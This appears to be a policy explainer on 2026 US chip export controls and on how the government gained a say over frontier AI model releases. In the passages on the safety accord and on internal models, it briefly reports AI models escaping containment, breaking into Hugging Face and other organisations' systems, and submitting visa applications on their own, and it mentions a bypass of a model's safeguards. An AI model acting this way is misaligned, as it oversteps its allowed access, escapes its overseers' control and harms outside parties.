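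The industry replies that data centres bring jobs and tax revenue. A study by the accounting firm PwC for the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, credited the industry with 4.7 million American jobs and about $163 billion in taxes in 2023. Most of those jobs are at suppliers and at businesses where the workers spend their pay. Virginia's legislative auditors found in 2024 that a typical data centre employs about 1,500 people at the height of construction but only about 50 once it is running. The tax argument is stronger, at least in places that don't give up the revenue through tax breaks. Loudoun County in Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, gets a large part of its budget from taxes on them.

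The federal government can't easily overrule a town that refuses a data centre, because states and local governments control most land use. The permitting law offers them technical advice on data centres but doesn't take away their power to refuse. Local bans may just move projects to towns that allow them. If enough towns refuse, federal land will become more attractive, since local zoning rules generally don't apply there. A company that had turned down the government's sites in 2026 might then have to accept them, along with any security conditions officials attached.

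## What do export controls on advanced chips do, and how well have they worked?

American export controls forbid companies to sell the most powerful AI chips to Chinese buyers without a government licence. The controls have probably left Chinese developers with much less computing power than they would otherwise have had, but the best Chinese models in 2026 were still only months behind the best American ones. Because the controls cost American companies money, they were good evidence that the government was motivated by security. That evidence became weaker in 2025, when the government began allowing some chip sales in return for a share of the revenue.

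### How the licence requirement works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of controlled goods. A company that wants to export one must apply for a licence and state the buyer and intended use. BIS also announces how it will treat applications. Under a "presumption of denial" it refuses nearly all of them, while under "case-by-case review" it may approve any. Officials can therefore allow or block a trade by changing this policy, without changing the list.

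Since November 2023, a seller has also needed a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, even if the chips are going somewhere else, such as to a subsidiary in Malaysia. Some exporters doubted whether this requirement had survived the rollback of a related rule in 2025, so BIS confirmed it in May 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

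American law wouldn't normally apply to the Taiwanese factories that make most of these chips. BIS controls their exports through the foreign direct product rule, which covers goods that a foreign factory makes with certain American technology, software or machines. Every leading chip factory uses some of these. The October 2022 controls extended the rule to advanced chips, as Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022) explains.

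A factory also needs a BIS licence before it can deliver chips to certain Chinese designers on the Entity List, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. But *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that Huawei could get around this requirement by using other companies to buy chips for it. Since early 2025, factories have had to presume that an advanced chip is a restricted AI chip unless they have good evidence that it isn't.

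BIS can fine a company up to $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the sale, whichever is greater, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges. BIS can also put a foreign buyer on the Entity List. After a sale, though, officials depend heavily on paperwork, tips and occasional visits. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) warns that licence conditions are hard to audit once the chips are in China.

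### Which chips are too powerful?

BIS rates a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP:

**TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length**

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip works with. Chips can usually do more operations per second on shorter numbers, so multiplying operations per second by bit length makes the different formats comparable. A chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more needs a licence.

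Nvidia advertises 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16 bits for its H100 chip. That figure assumes a shortcut that skips some calculations, and BIS doesn't count the shortcut. Without it, the speed is half as high, so the TPP is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. The TPP is the same at 8 bits, because the chip does twice as many operations per second. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China, does 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, for a TPP of 2,368.

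| Nvidia chip | Trillion operations per second at 16 bits | TPP | Compared with the limit of 4,800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | Just above |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | About half |
| H100 and H200 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 3.3 times |
| B200 (Blackwell generation) | About 2,250 | About 36,000 | 7.5 times |

Nvidia almost certainly designed the H20 to score just below an export limit. Since 2023, BIS has also controlled some weaker chips, and one of those limits starts at a TPP of 2,400, 32 points above the H20's score.

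The TPP threshold also doesn't account for memory. The H20 can move 4 terabytes of data a second to and from its memory, compared with 3.35 for the H100, and this speed matters a lot when a trained model is answering questions. So the H20 is good for running a large model, even though it is a poor chip for training one.

### Advances and retreats

| Date | What the government did | Effect on the controls |
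|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricted advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for China | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Changed the threshold to catch chips that Nvidia had adapted for China | Tighter |
| December 2024 | Added 140 companies and other bodies to the Entity List | Tighter |
| January 2025 | Issued the diffusion rule, with licences for chips worldwide | Tighter on paper |
| April 2025 | Required a licence for the H20 | Tighter |
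| May 2025 | Announced that it would not enforce the diffusion rule | Looser |
| July–August 2025 | Agreed to license the H20 in return for 15 per cent of the revenue | Looser |
| December 2025–January 2026 | Opened the way for H200 sales to China | Looser |
| November 2026 | Restricted Chinese companies' use of chips in overseas data centres | Tighter |

The first threshold, set in 2022, failed quickly. It required a licence only for chips that were both powerful and had very fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800, which kept the A100's computing power but had slower connections, and Chinese companies could buy it legally for about a year. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* adds that a maker could understate a chip's connection speed or let customers adjust it after the sale. The bureau had also underestimated how far a developer could get with very large numbers of weaker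 chips.

In October 2023, BIS dropped connection speed from its test for which chips to restrict, as Access Partnership's *Access Alert* describes. The change extended the controls to both the A800 and the H800, a similar version of the H100. Rhodium Group's *All In* credits the bureau with correcting its mistake within a year, which is fast for a regulator. But Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit the new limits, so in both rounds it adapted faster than the government did.

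The diffusion rule, the Biden administration's last large step, would have exempted close allies from most restrictions and limited how many chips most other countries could buy. It also covered some model weights. After protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration told enforcement officials on 13 May 2025 to ignore the rule, two days before companies had to comply. The bureau promised a replacement, according to an update to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), and the replacement came 18 months later.

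The decisions on the H20 and H200 are the hardest to explain as security policy. In April 2025, the government stopped sales of the H20, which has a TPP of 2,368. Eight months later, President Trump agreed to sales of the H200, which has a TPP of 15,832, nearly seven times as much. The conditions followed in January 2026, and Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* lists a 25 per cent tariff, independent testing, checks on customers and a cap on volume. Chips qualify for case-by-case review if their TPP is below 21,000 and their memory bandwidth is below a set limit. The TPP limit seems to have been chosen to fit existing products, since AMD's competing MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900.

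A tariff doesn't make a chip less useful to the Chinese military. If officials thought the H20 was dangerous in April, the tariff doesn't explain why they accepted a much stronger chip in December. They may have changed their minds about the danger or cared more about trade. Either way, a company or a foreign government could reasonably conclude that the controls were negotiable.

### The rule on renting chips abroad

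A Chinese company that can't buy chips can rent them in another country's data centre. The licence requirement long did not cover such rentals, because the chips never go to China and the company never owns them. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* describes how iFlytek, a Chinese AI company, got access to Nvidia's A100s through cloud providers in the first phase of the controls.

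The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), issued on 19 November, requires a seller to get a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies. A data centre also needs a licence if it takes on such customers later. Those already serving them have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or risk losing access to future chips. The rule doesn't ban serving these companies outright, because the bureau will review applications case by case.

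Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that "significant" means a combined TPP of more than 12 million. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the limit is about 758 H100s. By its own account, DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, so the limit allows a little over a third of that cluster. A Chinese developer could still run experiments or train a small model, but would struggle to train a leading one.

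It could also try to rent just under the limit in several places. The bureau has partly dealt with this by adding together data centres that share work over a network. The exemption for "commercial recommender systems", which choose the posts or products an app shows its users, will be harder to police. The same chips can train a language model, so an inspector would have to look at the software to tell the difference.

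The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a high risk that someone will ship them on to other countries. Buyers with American parent companies are exempt if the exporter reports the sales. The same document formally ends the diffusion rule, including its controls on model weights.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule on remote access to AI chips but apparently didn't write it. Its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council. In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations says, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". This suggests that the White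 House had taken charge of chip policy, perhaps because it had lost confidence in the bureau.

### The defence bill

So far the executive branch has made nearly all of these decisions, and it can reverse them just as quickly. Congress is trying to write some limits into law. In July 2026, lawmakers moved to put three chip measures into the annual defence bill, and Beijing objected at once, as Chow (2026) reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. The three are:

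- **The AI Overwatch Act** would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.
- **The Chip Security Act** would require ways of checking where exported chips are.
- **The MATCH Act** would press allies such as the Netherlands to match American limits on selling chipmaking machines.

Nvidia and AMD lobbied the White House to remove or soften the provisions (Mills, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*, 2026). They don't seem to have succeeded. Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, agreed on 3 December (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). The negotiated text, released on 8 December, contained all three measures (Techkoll, *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina*, 2026, in Swedish). Both chambers still had to vote on it.

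Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measures have a good chance of becoming law. But the ban covers only chips at least a generation ahead of the H200, so the administration could keep approving H200 sales.

### How many chips get through?

Nobody knows how many restricted chips smugglers have taken to China, but the Center for a New American Security estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand arrived in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Smugglers typically buy through a company in a third country, which tells the seller that the chips are for its own use.

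The largest known allegations came out in 2026 and concern transfers of Nvidia chips to Chinese companies by Megaspeed, a company with its registered office in Singapore. Megaspeed announced an internal investigation by outside lawyers, according to PBS News' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025 as company conducts internal probe* (2026), which also reports the allegations. A headline shown with The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* puts the Nvidia sales to China connected with the affair at more than $7 billion, which would be more than 200,000 chips at roughly $30,000 each.

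These are allegations, and some of the sales may have been legal. Federal investigators are looking into whether anyone unlawfully rerouted chips, and the Commerce Department has restricted seven Asian firms (Nash 2026, *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties*). President Trump said the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, but that Nvidia should continue investigating its own compliance with export rules (Orton 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*).

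Mollman (2026), in *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny*, reports that lawmakers of both parties are also questioning how the administration has handled the controls. They have reason to ask about licences as well as smuggling, since licensed chips are just as useful as smuggled ones and Nash cites documents showing that the administration approved very large chip sales to Chinese companies.

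### What the controls have cost China

China makes far fewer advanced chips than it needs. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Huawei's best chip at the time, the Ascend 910C, did about 780 trillion operations per second at 16 bits by outside estimates, which gives it a TPP of roughly 12,500. At that speed, 200,000 chips would equal about 160,000 H100s. If the Center for a New American Security's middle estimate is right, smugglers brought nearly as much computing power into China in 2024 as Huawei could make in 2025.

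The shortage seems real, although Kessler had a reason to make his agency's controls look effective and other estimates of Huawei's output were higher. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated in late 2025 that Huawei's chips would supply about 5 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's that year, and 4 per cent in 2026, since Huawei was growing more slowly than Nvidia.

Chinese companies have described the same problem. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Moonshot's forecast of slower releases without overseas computing is more specific, but it came from unnamed sources.

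The gap in models is much smaller than the gap in chips. The scorecard of Aschenbrenner's predictions put it at three to six months in 2026, while Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had found an average lag of about seven months since 2023. The methods differ, so the figures don't show that the gap has shrunk. Both figures also depend on tests, and a model that does well on a test can be less useful for long, messy work.

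Several things could explain how China kept up with so few chips. Its developers rented computing power abroad, distilled American models, and had chips they had bought legally before each new rule. DeepSeek also found cheaper training methods. The measures of November 2026 blocked some of these options at once, so the gap in 2027 should be a better test of the controls than anything before it.

### Are the controls worth it?

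CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* describes the controls' first aim as choking off China's access to the future of AI. The argument for this is strongest if human-level AI is close. Once AI can do AI research, a country with ten times as many chips can run roughly ten times as many AI researchers, and even a lead of a few months could grow. If human-level AI is decades away, China has time to build its own chip industry, and the controls give it a strong reason to do so.

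Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that the controls have already backfired. They point out that the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed during three years of tightening, and say that the restrictions may have driven Chinese companies to build cheaper models and give them away. On OpenRouter, a service that sends users' requests to many different models, Chinese open-weight models made up less than 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 and about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026. China also refines roughly 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, and American export controls cannot change that.

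The timing doesn't prove that the controls narrowed the gap, because it might have closed faster if China could have bought as many chips as it liked, and there is no way to check. OpenRouter's figures are also better evidence of price than of ability, since developers can switch to a cheaper model in seconds. Still, Graylin and Rosenwasser are right that denying China chips hasn't stopped it from making models that the rest of the world wants to use.

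They also note that Beijing discouraged its own AI companies from buying H200s, even though the chips were better than the available Chinese ones. They argue that a country racing to AGI at any cost wouldn't refuse the better chip. But Beijing had just watched Washington allow, block and again allow the H20, so it could want AGI badly and still not want to depend on a supplier that might cut it off. The Chinese companies may have wanted the H200s, since Beijing would otherwise have had no need to discourage them from buying.

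Nvidia's Jensen Huang objects to the controls on commercial as well as strategic grounds. In May 2025 he called them "a failure" and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 per cent in four years. He thinks the ban gives Chinese rivals a protected market and the money to improve. He also thinks that if Nvidia could sell freely, Chinese developers would keep writing software for American chips and the United States would retain some influence over them.

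Huang gains if the government accepts his argument, but the stronger objection is that Beijing was funding a domestic chip industry years before the controls and has since turned down some of the American chips on offer. It would probably have protected Huawei even without the controls. The Institute for Security and Technology similarly argues that China keeps considerable leverage because it decides which imports to approve. Selling chips might slow China's move to its own suppliers, but Washington can't make China stay dependent.

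Marsh, who considers Plan A (a deal between the United States and China to slow down) the safest course, raises a different doubt. A larger American lead makes China more eager for a deal, because it expects to lose the race, but makes the United States less eager, because it expects to win. The controls therefore help if China is the reluctant side, but could make a deal less likely if the United States is. People at the AI Futures Project disagree about this.

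The controls could also make such a deal harder to verify, because inspectors would need to know where the chips are, and smuggled chips appear in nobody's records. Supporters can rightly answer that China would have fewer chips in total to inspect, but if it cheated, it would use the hidden ones. Marsh is more hopeful about limits on chipmaking machines, which slow China's own production, and about letting China buy chips with built-in ways to verify their location or use. Two of the three measures in the defence bill are roughly in line with these ideas, though their sponsors want to stop China getting the chips, while Marsh wants to be able to count them.

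## How has the government gained a say over which models are released?

The US government gained its say over new models mainly by making requests that AI companies found hard to refuse. At the start of 2026, officials could test only the models that companies chose to hand over. By July, they had forced one leading model off the market and delayed another's general release by twelve days, although Congress had passed no law on the subject. In the autumn, the White House returned some responsibility to the companies, which promised to hire auditors and check themselves.

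### Voluntary tests at CAISI

CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with companies. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first ones in 2024, when the office was called the AI Safety Institute. In May 2026, CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it evaluate their models before release and do related security research. It had renegotiated the earlier agreements to fit the commerce secretary's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan.

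In a typical test, a company gives CAISI's staff early access to a model, and the staff try to get it to help with dangerous tasks such as hacking or making biological weapons. They tell the company what they found, and the company decides what to do. This works well when both sides want the same thing. According to OpenAI, CAISI found two security flaws in 2025 in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Government testers can also draw on secret knowledge about weapons and foreign hackers that no company has.

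The agreements gave officials information but no power over a model's release. If CAISI found something alarming and the company wanted to go ahead anyway, CAISI's staff could only argue against it. In return, companies could deal with one office instead of several, because Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had made CAISI the industry's main point of contact in the government.

### The June executive order

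President Trump signed an executive order on new models on 2 June, after the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos Preview had alarmed officials. The White House had withdrawn an earlier version in May, and David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, contributed to the delay. The June order allowed the government up to 30 days of early access to new models, down from 90 in the May draft.

The best Chinese models are only three to six months behind, so a company that had to hold back a finished model for 90 days would lose between half and all of its lead. With a 30-day wait, it would lose between a sixth and a third. It would lose less if it handed over the model while still preparing the launch, as the White House presumably hoped.

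The scheme works roughly like this:

1. The NSA develops classified benchmarks for hacking, and companies can have their models measured against them.
2. If a model is good enough at hacking, the NSA's director can declare it a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before release.
4. Trusted partners can also get the model early, so that they can find and fix flaws in their own systems before criminals start using it.

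Keeping the benchmarks secret makes it harder for a developer to train a model to do well or badly on them, and stops foreign hackers from learning what the NSA worries about. But it also prevents outsiders from checking whether officials treat every company alike. Judging by the White House's official summary, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the benchmarks measure only hacking. A model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at designing biological viruses might therefore fall outside the scheme.

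Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) explains that the order gave officials no power to approve or block a launch. Under one clause, nothing in that section of the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The clause limits only what officials can do under the order itself. They kept the powers they already had under other laws, and they used one of those powers ten days later.

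### The restriction on Fable 5

On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict Anthropic's Fable 5, which was already open to the public, and Mythos 5, the model it was based on. The government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to an Anthropic statement that the software developer Willison (2026) quotes. Officials told the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Export law can apply inside the country because showing controlled technology to a foreigner there may legally count as exporting it.

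The CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that officials didn't order a general shutdown. Anthropic cut off every customer because it had to ensure that no foreigner could get in, and it presumably couldn't quickly check every user's nationality. Other developers could face the same problem. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised them to consider whether they also needed ways to check nationality.

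Anthropic complied but objected that the letter gave no specific details of the danger. It also disputed the seriousness of the reported method for bypassing Fable 5's safeguards.

Officials had a reasonable case for acting quickly. If users could get around the safeguards, anyone with a Fable 5 account could have had help from a model that was very good at hacking. But an American criminal could have used the same trick, so a ban on foreigners doesn't match the danger very well. Officials seem instead to have used the fastest legal tool they had, as most of the forecasts expected them to do in an emergency.

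The restriction was temporary, and Anthropic could still sell its best models to the public. In November, it released a successor, Fable 5.2, to the public with strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. But customers had learned that an American model could become unavailable in an evening, and AI companies that a voluntary scheme didn't protect them from a compulsory order.

### OpenAI's limited launch

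This seemed to affect OpenAI within two weeks. On 26 June, the company announced GPT-5.6 but limited access to a small group of trusted partners, whose identities it shared with the government. It had planned to release the model to everyone. Sam Altman called the restriction "bad news" and said OpenAI had imposed it at the government's request. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

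Officials acted on Fable 5 only after it had gone on sale. With GPT-5.6, they stepped in before the launch and needed only a request to influence who could use the model first. This is close to the stage of "conditional permission" that The Cairo Review described that month.

OpenAI may have given in because it had seen what happened to Anthropic, but only its managers know how much that mattered. The company also sold its services to the Pentagon and had its own reasons to worry about a model that was good at hacking. The delay lasted 12 days, well within the 30 that the June order allowed. So the voluntary scheme may also have been working more or less as the White House intended, even though officials hadn't finished writing it.

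### The unpublished August framework

Officials finished the detailed framework in early August, and the leading companies agreed to it. The White House didn't publish it, so most of what the public knows about its terms comes from news reports.

Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a think tank, gives the fullest criticism. Conner argues that the government's steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. He says the government decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when everybody else can have it. He considers the framework voluntary "in name only" and says companies agree to it because they have seen what export controls can do to a model.

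Under a real licensing system, officials can refuse a licence, and a company that goes ahead without one can expect a penalty. The GPT-5.6 case fits the first condition fairly well, since OpenAI changed its launch because officials asked. The evidence for penalties is weaker. Anthropic lost access to its market for a time, but officials gave a safety problem as their reason, and no company is known to have been penalised for launching a model against the government's wishes. None seems to have tried, which could mean that companies are afraid to or that officials have so far asked for little.

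Before Conner wrote, the administration had said in its June summary of the order that it was working "hand-in-hand" with industry, that it was "not in the business of picking winners and losers", and that the scheme was voluntary and ruled out licensing. Trump said in September that AI companies should police themselves. These statements don't really answer the criticism, because Conner agrees that the order ruled out licensing but complains that officials imposed it anyway.

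Conner also describes how a president could abuse the arrangement. Before an election, officials could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner and leave out its Democratic counterpart. They could also hold back one company's model while letting a rival release its own because the president's family had invested in the rival. These cases are hypothetical, and the Center for American Progress is close to the Democratic Party, but secrecy makes such abuses harder to detect. Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court over a contract in the same months, which made it easier to suspect that officials had singled the company out.

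The think tank doesn't object in principle to the government blocking a model. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to give the president a clear, temporary power to restrict models. Officials would have to disclose their actions, companies could challenge them in court, and Congress might be able to overrule the decision.

On 9 September, AI policy advocates made a narrower request in *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which asked Trump to publish the framework and develop it openly. The government could say publicly who decides, how long the decision takes and how a company can appeal, and still keep every test question classified. The best argument for secrecy is that test questions and thresholds could help an attacker, but that argument doesn't apply to the procedure.

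### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of six AI companies: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The text is about one page long, with the signatures on another.

They declared that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, a company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of checks:

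- **Internal controls:** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. It looks for dangers from hacking, biology and chemical weapons, and makes sure that its models don't break into other systems.
- **An internal team:** Separate staff check that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems.
- **An outside auditor:** An independent firm judges whether the controls are working.
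- **A board committee:** Independent directors receive reports from all of these people and make sure that the company acts on them.

This resembles how a listed American company checks its accounts, with internal controls, internal and external auditors, and an audit committee of the board. But financial audits are compulsory, auditors follow published standards, and a federal regulator inspects the auditors, whereas an AI company can choose its own auditor and help decide what counts as passing. Some private standards do exist, including one that the start-up AIUC released in 2025 with advice from AI companies and more than 250 executives of large firms (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*).

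Deutscher also notes that the six companies already did several of the things they promised. They had internal controls, but these didn't always work. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face had got past a mechanism meant to keep it off the internet, and Anthropic had reported four cases of its models entering other organisations' systems from test environments. An outside auditor could help, because a company may not notice that a control is faulty until a model gets past it.

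The accord isn't legally binding, though Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories left open whether to turn the measures into law later. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the accord as making self-regulation Washington's official response to a run of AI safety failures. Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" thanks to Trump.

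The accord gave the government no new say over releases. If anything, it went in the opposite direction from the events of June, since company boards and auditors would do the checking. But it didn't replace the August framework, and by October the companies were both promising to police themselves and showing their models to officials before launch.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days later, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. Its vice chairs include Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission, and Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official. Its powers were unclear when it began, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' to Win AI Race* (2026).

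The Force acted before it had held an official meeting. A State Department spokesman said that a model Anthropic was testing had submitted visa applications. In response, the Force's leaders told AI companies to report any such behaviour and correct it immediately. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, calls this a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the companies. The leaders warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", but did not say publicly what they would do if a company failed to do so.

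The first official meeting followed on 15 October. The members adopted a charter and asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risk. Gold's *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026) lists the report's subjects as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biology and other technologies with both civilian and military uses, and "model control and accountability". The charter also gave the Force 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI.

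Michael is building a system through which companies would warn the government early about break-ins, failed safeguards and other trouble. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, are in charge of following up the accord. Stan (2026), who reports these roles in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, adds that the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

The accord had no dates in it, so the Force agreed some with the six companies in early December. SpaceX now appeared in place of xAI, which it had taken over. The White House published these deadlines:

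- **By 31 December 2026:** Each company forms an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hires an outside auditor and announces a timetable for its technical safety controls.
- **By 31 January 2027:** Each company has minimum internal standards for those controls. It also aims to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review its compliance.

Deadlines make it much easier to see whether a company has kept its word. In January, for example, anyone will be able to ask whether Meta has hired an auditor. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The auditors will also start work a month before the companies must have minimum standards, so they may have little to audit against at first. And the companies will write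 those standards before the Force has settled what the government's role should be.

A broken promise could still have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission has long treated breaking a public promise to protect customers' privacy as deception. It could try to treat a broken safety promise the same way, though that would be a new use of the law. Its chairman, Ferguson, helps to run the Force, but there is no sign that he is planning this.

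### What Congress and Amodei propose

Members of Congress have tried to replace these informal arrangements with a law. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared the three main proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. States could keep their own stricter laws. In November, Amodei published a fourth proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

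| Proposal | Who decides | What the government could block | Would it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | A new Commerce Department regulator | Dangerous models | Partly: it could block a model, but there would be no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | A new Commerce Department regulator | Any advanced model that it has not approved | Yes, before release |
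| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | A new Commerce Department regulator, with evaluators inside the companies | Dangerous models, and growth in abilities beyond a set pace | Yes, but most measures would start after 18 months |
| Amodei's plan | The government, using risk assessments and outside tests | Risky training | Yes, if Congress made it law |

The proposals differ most in when the government would step in. Schiff would have it decide at release, which is simple to enforce because a company can't secretly sell a model to millions of people. Amodei would let it intervene during training, before a dangerous model exists. The plan also includes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait would directly slow the process in which AI speeds up AI research, but it would be harder to enforce than a rule about releases,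 because inspectors would have to know what a company's own researchers were doing with its models.

The SAFE AI Act draft would also make developers liable when their models harm other people through actions that nobody intended. This would give companies a financial reason to be careful even where the regulator had no rule. The draft had one Republican backer in early December, which gives it some claim to support from both parties.

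None of these bills had become law. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it in the new Congress. Trump, who had spoken against robust regulation in November, could also veto any that passed. So the proposals matter mostly as drafts that lawmakers could use quickly after a shock.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Sacks's charge of "regulatory capture" against Amodei's plan reflects a worry that strict rules help the companies that are already ahead. Risk assessments, outside tests and resident evaluators take money and staff time, which Anthropic can easily spare but a start-up might not.

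One reply is that the rules would cover only the few companies that train frontier models, and a company that can spend billions of dollars on a training run can also pay for a risk assessment. The 60-to-90-day wait would apply only to a company with a much stronger model, and its rivals could use the time to catch up. In late 2026, the leading company would often have been Anthropic. A company looking for protection from competitors would be unlikely to choose this rule, although it might accept it to get the others.

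Companies also say that they can't slow down alone. Fortune (2026) reported in July that a company that did so would risk losing ground to less careful rivals, so the labs wanted the same rules to apply to everyone at the same time. In September, Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, all backed Amodei's call for a slowdown. They may sincerely share a worry, but an agreement among four leading companies to slow down also resembles a cartel. Their motives are hard to separate, so it makes more sense to judge the rules themselves, for example by whether a small developer could comply with them.

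The objection applies at least as strongly to the administration's August framework, which smaller developers couldn't read. Congress would at least have to publish a bill, and small developers could object before it passed.

### Models that companies keep to themselves

Reviewing releases doesn't help with a model that its developer never releases. In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI had internal models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been hard to contain or control in tests. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely, and staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

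Keeping such a model inside the company protects the public from some kinds of misuse, since criminals can't sign up for it, but Anthropic said that this doesn't make the model safe. An unreleased model can still act on its own. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face and the Anthropic model that applied for visas were both still in testing. Spies could also steal an unreleased model, and the company could use it for months to build an even stronger one.

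Strict release reviews could make this problem worse. If a company expects officials to delay a launch or attach conditions, it has more reason to keep its best model for its own research and sell a weaker one. The government would then see less of the most advanced AI while believing it had reviewed every important model.

Some of the other measures would cover internal models better. The signatories of the accord promised controls during training as well as use, so their auditors should in principle look at internal models too. Michael's reporting system should cover accidents in testing. The SAFE AI Act draft and Amodei's plan go further by putting evaluators inside the companies. The MONITOR Act requires approval before release, so it seems to leave the largest gap in covering internal models.

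All of this would need people who understand the models and whom the companies trust with their secrets, and the government had few of them in 2026. An evaluator who works inside a company for years may also come to share its views, as some inspectors in other industries have.

### The request to pause cryptography research

In early December, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and software updates secure. According to Digg's summary, *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*, the agency wanted any further work limited to a small team that coordinated with it. The companies had told the government about weaknesses their models had helped find.

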